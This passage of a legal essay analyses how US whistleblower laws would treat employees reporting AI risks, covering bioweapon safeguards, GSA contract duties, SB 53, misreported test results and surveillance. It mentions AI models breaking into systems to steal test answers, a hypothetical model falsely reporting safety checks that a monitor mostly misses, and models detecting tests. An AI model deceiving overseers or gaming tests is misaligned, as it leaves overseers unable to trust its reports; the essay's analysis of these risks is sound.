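An employee who is worried about stolen weights would therefore do better to explain how the theft could get somebody hurt. "A rival state could copy this model" describes a strategic loss, while "Whoever copies this model can remove its safeguards, and in our tests it then gave accurate help with a dangerous pathogen" at least describes a danger to public health. The second claim is still fairly weak, because nobody is harmed unless a thief steals the model and somebody then uses it to attack people. Dean Dennis, the computer security officer who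 described how an insider could copy classified media, lost on that point for a similar reason. If the contractor has broken a security rule, the employee would be wiser to report that violation.

### Help with a biological weapon

In the second sample warning, tests show that a model gives serious help with making a biological weapon, and safeguards are missing. That situation does not necessarily break a law. LawAI discusses a similar case, in which a company releases such a model after its own tests. California's general whistleblower statute would not protect an employee who reported the release, LawAI explains, because that statute requires a violation. Under Section 4712 and Part 708, an employee who gives the sample warning can rely on the danger instead.

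Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates the evidence that such an employee might have. The company now acts as though its models can significantly help people create, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, according to a summary on the investment platform Webull. Anthropic did not say that its models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check a model's conversations and block help with such weapons. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms through which outside workers gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, but for many of them the checks were not good enough to stop even the less capable class of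 attackers that Anthropic plans for. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so nobody reviewed what the classifiers would have caught.

Suppose an employee of a federal contractor had discovered a gap like this while it was still open. The danger she reported would be about as severe as any, since a biological attack could kill a great many people. She could also be specific, naming the missing safeguard, the platform, the number of people with access and the weakness in how vendors screened them. Her warning would be much closer to the Senate's example of an inadequate cooling system than to a general complaint that AI companies are careless about biology.

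The employer would argue that harm also requires a user who intends to kill, who gets help from the model that he could not have found elsewhere, and who then obtains materials, does difficult laboratory work and releases the result. If each step is improbable, the whole sequence is very improbable. The employer might also argue that treating a model "as though" it had crossed a threshold is a precaution and proves nothing about what the model can do.

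Anthropic's later review would help the employer a little. The company had another model read every message people sent during the eleven months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Constantin reports that 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and that all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Those 62 were among about 133 million exchanges, or roughly one in two million.

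But an employee who spoke up while the classifiers were off would not have had these figures. They came from a later search of the raw transcripts, and the missing logs were part of the problem she was reporting. She could not "readily" have learned that there were only 62, so the number should count for little in judging whether her belief was reasonable. It might count for more if she repeated the warning after the company published the number.

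A judge may be reluctant to call the danger of misuse specific, because the model will not start an epidemic by itself and the harm depends on an unknown person's future crime. But the case law helps the whistleblower here. Judge Dyk's 2010 opinion in Chambers's case lists *Braga v. Department of the Army* among the successful claims. Braga, who designed body armour, had warned that real anti-personnel mines were much more powerful than the threat the Army had told him to design for, and that soldiers who relied on the armour could die. The board protected his disclosure even though the harm depended entirely on an enemy laying mines. The danger Chambers warned about also depended on other people, the drivers who crashed.

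The difference between Braga and Dennis is probably evidence that someone was trying to cause the harm. An army expects its enemy to use mines, whereas Dennis had never seen anyone steal classified media. An employee of an AI company can now offer some evidence of this kind. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO, a news outlet, reports that unnamed actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request concerned making a virus more harmful. A stopped attempt also shows that safeguards work, which could weaken the employee's case, but not by much if the complaint is that the safeguards are missing.

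I think this is the best of the three claims as worded, but only because it includes the words "and safeguards are missing". A report that a model has a dangerous capability would probably fail in the same way as the report of slippery algae if working safeguards protected the public from it. Without those safeguards, the claim has a reasonable chance in federal court under Section 4712. Its chance is lower before OHA, because the Sharpe decision rested on the low probability of harm.

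### Can severity make up for low probability?

Suppose that the employee estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use the unguarded model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number killed:

0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year.

A safety engineer might treat a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of this attack as seriously as a machine that kills ten people every year, but a tribunal almost certainly would not. The machine meets all the Chambers factors because it has known victims and will have more. The attack has only about a 1% chance of happening even over a decade, so an employer would argue that it depends on the "speculative or improbable conditions" that the 2008 Chambers opinion excludes.

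None of the decisions considered here expressly lets severity make up for a low probability. When Judge Dyk reviewed earlier cases in 2010, he found that successful employees had shown either harm that had already happened or detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. Johnston's case, about nuclear weapons, comes closest to an exception. A serious accident was presumably unlikely in any given year, even with badly trained safety managers, yet Dyk included the case among the successes because her account of the risks was so detailed. The court had decided only that she had alleged enough for the board to hear her, and did not say that the severity of a nuclear accident had affected its decision. Still, it is hard to see how her claim could have got that far if a low yearly probability always ruled out protection.

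Multiplying the two numbers would also create a practical problem, because nobody has measured the 1 in 1,000. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls from ten deaths a year to one death every ten years. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from records of how often pumps and valves fail. No comparable record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a judge who used expected deaths would be relying largely on the employee's guess.

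A court could instead require a lower probability of harm when the harm would be very severe, while still requiring good evidence for each step leading to it. The Chambers factors allow this, since the Federal Circuit assigned them no weights, and this approach would explain both Johnston's case and the Senate's reactor example. It would also prevent an employee from winning merely by imagining something terrible. But an employee's lawyer would have to argue for this approach, and no tribunal is yet bound to accept it.

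The law doesn't require her to put a probability in her report, and if she writes "1 in 1,000", others can reply that she has admitted the danger is improbable. She would give better evidence by describing precisely which safeguard is missing, who can get past it and what the model then provides, and she is more likely to be right about those facts.

### The model that does not exist yet

The third warning comes from a researcher who has no incident to cite but argues that the next model will probably deceive the people who oversee it. Many serious people share her worry. In the same *Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low", but it chose the more cautious rating because recent incidents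 had made it less certain.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the company's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect an increase in risk.

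This is the researcher's best evidence. If limited capability is the main reason not to worry about the current model, there is less reason not to worry about a more capable successor. She could add that Anthropic acknowledges two limitations in its own analysis, that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow and that models may realise they are being tested more often than the company believes. An observer who had read this could reasonably worry that the next model will behave badly and that the usual tests will miss it.

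The employer should nevertheless win fairly easily. METR's review supports only the claim that the outcome cannot be ruled out, so the researcher cannot cite it to show that the outcome is probable. The review is also limited evidence about any model, since Jurkovic and colleagues were judging an argument, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

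She has also not said what harm would follow. A model that lies to its overseers is alarming, but a lie injures no one until somebody relies on it, and she has not said who would do so or for what purpose. The 2008 Chambers opinion quoted an earlier board decision that denied protection to an "ill-defined peril" involving no particular person, place or thing. It also cited a 1999 Federal Circuit case, *Herman v. Department of Justice*, for the rule that a danger that might only arise in the future does not count. As worded, the third warning has both problems, so I expect it to fail, possibly before a hearing, as the Kulkarnis' claims did.

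A warning about a model that has not been built could still meet the test. In Johnston's case, the change in nuclear safety management was only a proposal when she objected to it. A plan can evidently create a specific enough danger if it is definite and the employee can explain what will go wrong when managers carry it out. A danger from the next model is usually harder to specify because its developers have not yet decided how to train it, where to use it or what it will control, and they can still change their minds. An approved plan to put a named model in charge of a named system by a certain date would be much closer to Johnston's situation.

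### Reasonable belief when experts disagree

Even a better version of the warning will face the objection that other experts disagree with her. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no agreed way to test whether stronger AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over. Good scores on a company's tests may mean only that training taught its models to pass them. If Cotra is right, an employer can nearly always find a qualified witness who disagrees with the employee, and the employee can often find one who agrees.

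The wording of the test favours the employee. She has to show only that a disinterested observer *could* reasonably reach her conclusion, not that most observers would. The history of Chambers's case supports this reading. When the board reconsidered it, one of its two members thought several of her statements revealed a danger and the other thought none did. The Federal Circuit then held that her belief about the parkway was reasonable. Judge Dyk relied partly on her expertise in public safety and her knowledge of the area, which at least partly answers whether a specialist's training counts.

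Disagreement among experts probably should not be enough to defeat a report of danger either. The 2008 ruling for Chambers concerned debatable policies, which are not quite the same as scientific disputes. But if an employee can report a danger that results from a policy on which reasonable people differ, she should also be able to report a danger when reasonable specialists disagree about the evidence for it.

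The employer can still use the disagreement to attack her evidence of likelihood. That is what happened to Sharpe, whose colleague did not think that damaged insulation made a fault more likely. So it helps to be clear about what the experts disagree on:

- If they disagree about what happened, for instance whether a model sent a message or a maintenance script did, the records that she had or could easily have obtained should decide whether her belief was reasonable.
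- If they agree about what happened but not about what it means, she has a good argument that her interpretation is one that an observer could share.
- If they disagree only about how future models will behave, she may have a perfectly reasonable opinion, but she will struggle to show a danger that is likely and specific.

Most evidence about misalignment seems open to disagreement about what it means. METR found this when it studied a related question, how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. An employee could cite this to show that informed people can draw different conclusions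 from the same facts, including hers, while an employer could cite it to show that the facts do not point to any particular danger.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a whistleblower case, the imaginary observer has the facts that the employee knew, which may be far more informative than anything the public has seen. So an employer cannot show that an insider was unreasonable just by pointing out that outsiders, who have read only published documents, are less worried. Getting the unpublished facts in front of a judge may be difficult, however.

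In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Reporting that a model has crossed such a threshold is a more useful way to frame a disputed warning, because others can check the claim against test results and the employee doesn't have to predict a catastrophe. Crossing the threshold does not by itself show a danger to anyone's health or safety, though, so she would have to explain what the company meant the threshold to warn of and what protection is now missing.

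### Rewriting the third warning

The researcher's original report might read: "The next model will probably deceive the people who oversee it." Suppose that she works at a national laboratory that is about to let an AI model run a robot arm, and that she has done some tests. She could write this instead:

> "Before each job, the model must check that nobody is within reach of the arm. In 14 of 200 test runs last week, it reported that it had done the check when it had not. Our monitoring software detected 5 of the 14. On Monday the model starts running about 40 jobs a day in a room where technicians load samples by hand, and no other device will stop the arm if someone is in the way. In March a more capable successor, trained in the same way, will replace it. The logs are attached. I ask that we keep people out of the room until we fix this."

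In this invented example, the model gave a false report in 7% of runs, so at 40 jobs a day one would expect nearly three skipped checks daily. If the monitor performs as it did in testing, it will miss about two of them. A judge no longer has to assess a theory about machine deception, only the chance that a technician is near the arm when that happens. The harm is a serious injury, the people at risk are the technicians, and the danger begins on Monday. If the laboratory dismissed her for sending this warning, I expect she would satisfy the danger category under Part 708, which covers danger to employees. Under Section 4712, she would probably also have to argue that the technicians count as members of the public.

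She also doesn't say that the model *wants* to deceive anyone, since the logs show false reports whatever the cause. She avoids the word "imminent", which hurt Sharpe's case, but asks for something that can be done at once, so her conduct matches the danger she describes. She attaches the logs so that nobody can later say she only asserted a conclusion.

Her original warning was entirely about the successor model, which now takes up one sentence of her report. That sentence is still the weakest part, because tests of one model are uncertain evidence about another. But the rest of the report now gives her prediction a basis that an outsider can examine, because the new model will have the same training and job as the tested one, and a monitor known to miss most false reports.

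Careful wording cannot replace test results. If the researcher had only her argument about future models, and added a robot and a date to make it sound specific, she would be describing a danger for which she had no evidence, and the employer would quickly find that out. She could honestly make only the narrower claim that the laboratory plans to rely on a monitor nobody has tested against false reports, in a room where people will be within reach of the robot's arm. That claim would be weaker than the one supported by the logs, but much stronger than a prediction about what the next model will probably do.

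## When does an AI concern reveal a violation of law or an abuse of authority?

A person who broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal test answers would commit a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's models broke in during July 2026. But a prosecutor cannot charge a model, and nobody had told the models to do it, so it is hard to name a person who violated the statute.

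Most unsafe model behaviour falls into the same gap, because no federal statute generally requires a model to tell its overseers the truth or a developer to keep it inside a test environment. An employee who wants to rely on the category for violations of law therefore has to find a rule that a person, a company or an agency broke. The cases of Jon Sharpe and Addam Pack showed that looking for such a rule is worthwhile, but AI has very few detailed safety codes like those for wiring and respirators.

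### What counts as a "law, rule, or regulation"

None of the three whistleblower laws defines this phrase. A statute clearly qualifies, and so does a regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations. "Rule" is harder to interpret because agencies issue many documents that contain instructions but are not regulations.

The leading case concerns a lawyer, Flynn. According to the Fourth Circuit, he ran the section of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that helps the agency decide appeals, and he thought the backlog of appeals violated two provisions of the SEC's rules of practice. He arranged to meet the new chairwoman in May 2013 and planned to raise the problem. The meeting did not take place, and the SEC dismissed him shortly afterwards.

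FedManager's *In First Federal Whistleblower Retaliation Case, Fourth Circuit Explores Definition of “Rule”* explains that the court borrowed the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition of a rule, which covers nearly any agency statement "of general or particular applicability" meant to carry out law or policy in the future. The first provision seemed to fit that definition. Flynn still lost on it because its wording was aspirational and left the timing to the commission's discretion, so nobody could reasonably think that missing its targets was a "violation". The court sent the second provision back for separate analysis.

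Flynn's case suggests that, for an employee with an AI concern, a document's title matters less than whether its wording imposes a requirement. A contractor can violate "The contractor must notify the agency within seven days," but probably can't violate "Developers should strive for robust oversight," even if that sentence appears in a formal regulation.

A whistleblower doesn't have to cite the legal provision by number. In *Langer v. Department of the Treasury* (2001), the Federal Circuit accepted that an employee's words and the circumstances can be enough if they clearly point to an identifiable violation. A report that a model is "unethical" or "out of control" does not point to one.

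### A contract clause written for AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, now has a contract clause for agency purchases of large language models or products that depend on them. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

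The GSA's AI contract clause imposes some definite duties. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens the model's guardrails, makes its output more biased, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

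Suppose a contractor updates the model behind an agency's research assistant, and the new version answers questions about pathogens that the old one refused. Two weeks later, nobody has told the agency. An employee who reports this can point to a written duty and a missed deadline, without having to estimate the risk of death. The second sample warning, about a model that helps with a biological weapon, could therefore qualify as a report of a violation as well as a report of danger. This applies only if the safeguards have become weaker, because if the agency bought a model that never had them, there is no change to report.

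The contractor could argue that it only breached a contract and did not violate a law or rule, because the clause binds it through the contract it signed. Section 4712 also lists "gross mismanagement of a Federal contract" separately, which would add little if every breach of contract were already a violation of law. GSA also issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its usual acquisition regulation. Will describes the deviation as essentially policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking.

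The employee has a good reply, because a standard text that an agency issues to carry out its AI policy fits the broad definition in Flynn's case, whether or not the agency has finished its rulemaking. She also only has to show that an observer could reasonably see a violation of a rule. Her argument is strongest for the notice deadlines and weaker for the duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy. That duty leaves so much to the contractor's judgment that she would need evidence that the contractor barely tried.

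She would have more trouble with a term that one agency negotiated for one contract, because it is harder to call that a rule. She would have a stronger argument if she showed that the contractor hid its breach while asking for payment, which can violate the false-claims law discussed below.

All of these terms meet Section 4712's requirement of a link to a federal contract. The requirement is usually met even when the developer sells through another company. For example, the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through the contractor Carahsoft, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Section 4712 covers subcontractors' staff, and the GSA clause requires the main contractor to pass many of its duties to subcontractors that handle government data.

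### Memoranda and directives

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to stop using systems that fall short of minimum practices. The memorandum binds agencies, so a contractor cannot normally violate it, but Section 4712 does not specify who must commit the violation. An employee who learns that an agency skipped the tests on her company's model can therefore argue that the agency broke a rule related to the contract.

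She should first check for a waiver, because the memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer grant one. If the agency has published the waiver, her belief may not be reasonable, because she could readily have found it. The President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so an executive order fits the definition in Flynn's case less neatly than an agency's instructions for carrying it out. Citing those instructions, or the statute behind them, is safer.

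The department's directives bind a national laboratory mainly through its operating contract. *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists the orders that apply to Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, including orders on records management and independent oversight. None of the titles in that part of the list mentions AI, but an employee may not need an order that does. For example, managers who delete the logs of a test in which a model escaped may well violate the order on records. Several entries show orders removed or added in August 2026, so an employee needs the version of the list that was in force when the events happened.

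### When a safety promise becomes a legal duty

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. On its own, a framework is a promise to the public, so an employee who reports that her company broke it has not reported a violation of any law, rule or regulation, however serious the breach.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer's framework requires a particular test before release and managers skip it, the company has now broken state law, whereas before SB 53 it would only have broken its own promise.

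This also makes it more useful to report that a model has crossed a company's early-warning threshold. If the framework requires stronger security at that point and managers proceed without it, an employee can report the missing security as a violation.

The company keeps a good deal of control because it writes the framework. It can use words such as "expect" and "may", which leave little to violate, and it can loosen a commitment before it becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the material change and its reasons. It is therefore essential to read the version of the framework that was in force at the time.

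SB 53 has its own whistleblower clauses, but an employee may want to rely on Section 4712 as well. Section 4712 does not limit "law" to federal law. Part 708 uses the phrase "Federal health or safety law" in its provision on refusing work but omits "Federal" from its provision on disclosures, which suggests that the disclosure provision was not meant to exclude state law either.

Section 4712 requires a link to a federal contract. That link is fairly clear if the company also supplies the untested model to an agency, but probably missing if only private customers use it.

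A framework can become enforceable in other ways. An agency can write it into a contract, in which case the arguments about contract clauses apply. Or the company can falsely tell the agency that it follows the framework, which makes the law on false statements relevant.

### Misreported test results

In the fourth sample warning, a contractor misreports safety test results to the agency that paid for the tests. Two federal statutes are likely to apply. 18 U.S.C. 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The False Claims Act, a civil statute, applies when someone knowingly submits a false claim for government money or uses a false record to support one. Under the Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and the falsehood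 must be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the decision to pay.

Take a contract that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of 2,000 dangerous requests. In testing, it refuses 1,760, which is 88%. Managers then label 160 of the 240 failures "malformed" and leave them out:

1,760 ÷ 1,840 = 95.7%.

They send the agency the second figure without mentioning the exclusions, and attach an invoice.

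An employee who has compared the two sets of results has strong evidence. The figure concerns a condition of the contract, the agency is about to pay, and the model meets the requirement only because of the exclusions. She needs facts from which an observer could reasonably conclude that the managers intended to deceive someone or did not care whether the figure was true. She doesn't have to prove that they intended to deceive.

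She also doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. It might be harmless at 88%, and the agency might have set the target too high.

Her claim would be weaker if the 160 requests really were malformed. She could easily check by reading a few of them, and she should do so before accusing anyone. Her claim would also be weaker if the contractor had disclosed the exclusions and defended them. Specialists often disagree about how to score a test, and using a debatable method that the agency knows about is not lying. The Supreme Court also said in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if the government regularly pays despite knowing that a requirement has not been met, this is strong evidence that the requirement is not material.

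The setting can change which statute applies:

- If the contractor gives the false figure in a bid, Section 4712 still covers the report, because its link to a federal contract expressly includes "the competition for or negotiation of a contract".
- If it gives the figure in a voluntary briefing and asks for no money, the False Claims Act may not apply, but 18 U.S.C. 1001 can.
- If it gives the figure only in a blog post, neither statute is an obvious fit. A large developer might have violated SB 53, but the employee would have to connect the post to a federal contract.

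The False Claims Act also bans retaliation for lawful efforts to stop a false claim, and it provides for double back pay. Under Section 4712, an employee who brings or gives evidence in a proceeding about waste, fraud or abuse on a federal contract automatically counts as having made a covered disclosure.

At a national laboratory, she could rely on Part 708's fraud category, which does not contain the word "substantial". The eCFR text excludes complaints about misconduct that an employee deliberately caused or knowingly joined "without direction from the employer", so an evaluator who deleted the 160 requests because her manager told her to can still complain.

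### Unlawful surveillance

The fifth sample warning is that an agency is using a model for unlawful surveillance. Whether the warning qualifies depends much more on what data the agency feeds into the model and how it got that data than on the model itself.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from their phone company. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) makes it a crime for officials to conduct electronic surveillance that no statute authorises. The Wiretap Act restricts the interception of calls and messages. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as by protesting, unless the person consents, a statute expressly permits it, or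 the records are part of authorised law enforcement.

A contractor's employee has a clear case if she reports that an agency is using the contractor's model to transcribe and sort calls that officials intercepted without a required court order. The violation relates to the contract because the agency is using the model to carry it out. If a judge had secretly approved the interception, she would be wrong, but her belief could still be reasonable if she had no way to learn of the order. It probably wouldn't be reasonable if her work instructions cited the order.

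She should name a statute as well as the Constitution. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that "law", in another part of the WPA's protection for disclosures, means only a statute, as the Federal Circuit's *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016) recounts. An employer could argue that the same definition excludes the Fourth Amendment here. That argument should fail, because the Supreme Court was deciding what can prohibit a disclosure, not what wrongdoing an employee can disclose. She can avoid the dispute entirely by citing FISA or the Privacy Act.

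Because of Section 4712's exclusion for intelligence work, this route is open mainly to people whose models serve other parts of government.

Concerns about data that the government buys are harder to classify. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that agencies can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can then combine these records into a picture of almost anyone's life. Amodei thinks the law has not caught up with AI. If he is right about the current law, an employee who reports only that an agency is profiling people from purchased data has described conduct that is alarming but lawful.

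She may still find a violation in the details. The profiles might record which protests people attended, or the agency might have built a searchable file on named people without publishing the notice that the Privacy Act requires. Reporting that the system has a field for attendance at demonstrations is a far better disclosure than calling the system mass surveillance.

### Unlawful, or only wrong?

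Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over whether its terms could prohibit lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Defense Department on terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

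Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon had defended illegal surveillance. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". The two sides disagreed over who should decide about uses that the law permits, or might permit. Anthropic wanted to rule out some of these uses by contract, while the department wanted to be limited only by the law.

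An employee cannot treat her company's position in such a dispute as a legal rule. If the department accepted Anthropic's ban and then broke it, she could at least argue that it had breached the contract. If the contract contained only "any lawful use", a report that officials had broken Anthropic's ban would reveal only a violation of company policy. Where the GSA clause applies, it also overrides any company terms that conflict with it.

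OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a limit in the company's contract on deliberately tracking Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". If officials used OpenAI's model to track Americans through purchased location data, they would probably breach the contract, even if no statute forbade it. The same tracking with another company's model might not breach any law or contract, if that company's contract had no similar limit.

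The contract's wording is open to dispute. It prohibits "intentional" surveillance, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* raises the question of what that means for Americans whose information officials collect incidentally in a large dataset. The digital-rights group EFF argues that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" offers little reassurance because the government has long interpreted those laws loosely. That history shows an employee that her reading of the law will meet resistance, but also that government approval does not settle whether a practice is lawful.

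What is lawful can also change. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), critics say the department could rewrite the policies that the contract relies on. OpenAI says its contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at signing. If OpenAI is right, a later change could make a use lawful even though it still breached the contract. An employee who reported that use would again have to argue that breaking a contract term violates a "rule".

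The Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use* found no statute specifically about autonomous weapons, only Defense Department policy, mainly Directive 3000.09. According to OpenAI's contract, that directive requires rigorous testing in realistic environments before deployment. An employee who learns that officials skipped the testing can report a violation of the directive, provided the directive still requires it at the time.

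Amodei also wrote that today's models are too unreliable for these weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. That is a claim about danger, and a lawful use can still be a substantial and specific danger. An employee with test results to support that claim would be in much the same position as Braga, whose warning about body armour the MSPB protected.

### When an official misuses a system that works

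Some misuse of AI is an abuse of authority even though it breaks no specific rule. Under Section 4712, an arbitrary act is an abuse of authority if it relates to a federal contract or grant and conflicts with the agency's mission or a contract's performance.

Suppose a benefits agency buys a model to find errors in applications, and the contractor delivers a working model on time. An official then uses it to search for applicants who signed a petition against the agency and puts their payments on hold. An engineer at the contractor sees the searches in the logs and reports them.

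The part of the definition about contract performance does not help her much, since the contractor performed successfully. She has to rely on the part about the agency's mission, which fits well because the agency exists to pay people who are entitled to benefits, and punishing critics is inconsistent with that. Choosing people based on a petition that has nothing to do with their eligibility also looks arbitrary.

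The contractor could argue that the abuse does not relate to a contract, because the official misused authority over benefits rather than over the contract. On this view, the category covers officials who rig a competition or order a supplier to hire a friend. The employee could answer that "relating to" is broad, that the official used the contracted system to carry out the abuse, and that Congress would not have mentioned the agency's mission if only contract administration mattered. Her reading is better, but a court might not accept it. If the official had searched the agency's own database by hand, the link to a contract would be very weak.

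Surveillance by a law enforcement agency is harder to fit into the definition of abuse of authority, because the agency's mission is to catch criminals. An official who uses the model too aggressively against suspects may be acting unlawfully, but his purpose is consistent with that mission. An official who uses it to follow a former partner is not serving that mission. So the fifth warning should be based on a violation of law when officials overreach in their ordinary work, and also on abuse of authority when they have a personal or political motive.

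Part 708 does not define abuse of authority. The MSPB's established definition under the WPA covers a federal official's arbitrary or capricious use of power that harms anyone's rights or benefits the official or people the official favours. If OHA used that definition, a laboratory employee would not have to prove anything about the agency's mission or show a link to a contract. The fifth warning would meet this definition more easily because unlawful monitoring almost always harms someone's rights.

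The Pentagon dispute offers an example that fits Section 4712's definition more clearly, though the parallel law for defence contractors would apply. Suppose an employee of another defence contractor was fired for telling an inspector general that the Pentagon was misusing its purchasing powers to punish Anthropic. Her disclosure would clearly relate to federal contracts.

The courts have disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on a designation under one statute and found that the government's stated security concerns were not earnest, FedScoop reported. In September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation under another statute. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority saw no link to Anthropic's public advocacy because the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Henderson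 dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the statute to cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on how its product could be used.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. But the whistleblower's protection would not depend on who wins, because if federal judges disagree about whether officials exceeded their powers, a disinterested observer could probably have concluded that they did.

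### How large must the violation be?

Part 708 requires a "substantial" violation but does not define the term. Sharpe's case gives some guidance. His report about the wiring met that standard even though the judge thought an accident unlikely, so whether a violation is substantial cannot depend only on the chance that it will injure someone.

The following invented examples suggest where a judge might draw the line for AI.

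| Source of the rule | Probably too small for Part 708 | Probably substantial |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI clause | Reporting a slight loss of accuracy two days late | Hiding for months that an update removed a guardrail |
| Energy Department order | Filing a test log in the wrong format | Destroying the logs of a test in which a model escaped |
| State frontier-AI law | Posting a revised framework a few days late | Releasing a model without a test that the framework requires |
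| False-statement and false-claims law | A rounding error that changes nothing | Leaving out failures so that the model appears to pass |
| Surveillance law | A minor omission from a Privacy Act notice | Reading people's messages without a required court order |

A laboratory employee with one of the smaller violations should consider Section 4712 instead, which sets no minimum size for a violation. She might also be able to combine several small violations, since ten late notices about the same weakened guardrail, for example, look more like concealment than carelessness.

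### Refusing to take part

Part 708, unlike Section 4712, gives employees a right to refuse work when they reasonably fear serious injury. The fear counts as reasonable if a reasonable person in the employee's position would see a substantial risk of a serious accident, injury or damage to health, or if the employee lacks the training or skills to do the work safely. The second condition could become important as models design more experiments. If managers tell a technician to carry out an AI-written procedure with a pathogen she has never been trained to handle, she can refuse because she lacks the training, without having to prove that the procedure is wrong.

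The right to refuse unlawful work applies only if the work would violate a "Federal health or safety law". An evaluator who refuses to sign a false test report is unlikely to qualify, because laws against fraud are not health or safety laws. An engineer who refuses to build an unlawful surveillance tool is also unlikely to qualify. Both would be safer if they also reported the problem, because Part 708 could protect the report even if it did not protect the refusal.

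The word "law" in Part 708's refusal provision may not cover regulations. Rainey, a State Department employee, said he had refused an order because it would have made him violate a federal purchasing regulation. The Federal Circuit held that the WPA's right to disobey, which then referred only to "a law", did not cover regulations. Congress later widened that right, and the Merit Systems Protection Board now describes it as covering orders that would violate "a law, rule, or regulation". Part 708's provision still refers only to "law", so a laboratory could argue that it does not protect a refusal based on a safety regulation. An employee in that position should explain which injury she fears as well as which regulation she would break.

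## When is a badly run AI programme "gross mismanagement"?

An organisation can run an AI programme badly without breaking a rule or endangering anyone. Managers might buy a model that does not work and keep using it because they have already announced it as a success. An employee who reports this has to rely on the categories for gross mismanagement and gross waste. The sixth sample warning, about managers who keep an AI tool in service after their own tests showed that it fails, relies mainly on the gross mismanagement category.

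The most useful precedent is a Federal Circuit decision of 22 September 2026, No. 25-1114, which concerns an AI tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

### The tool that made veterans wait longer

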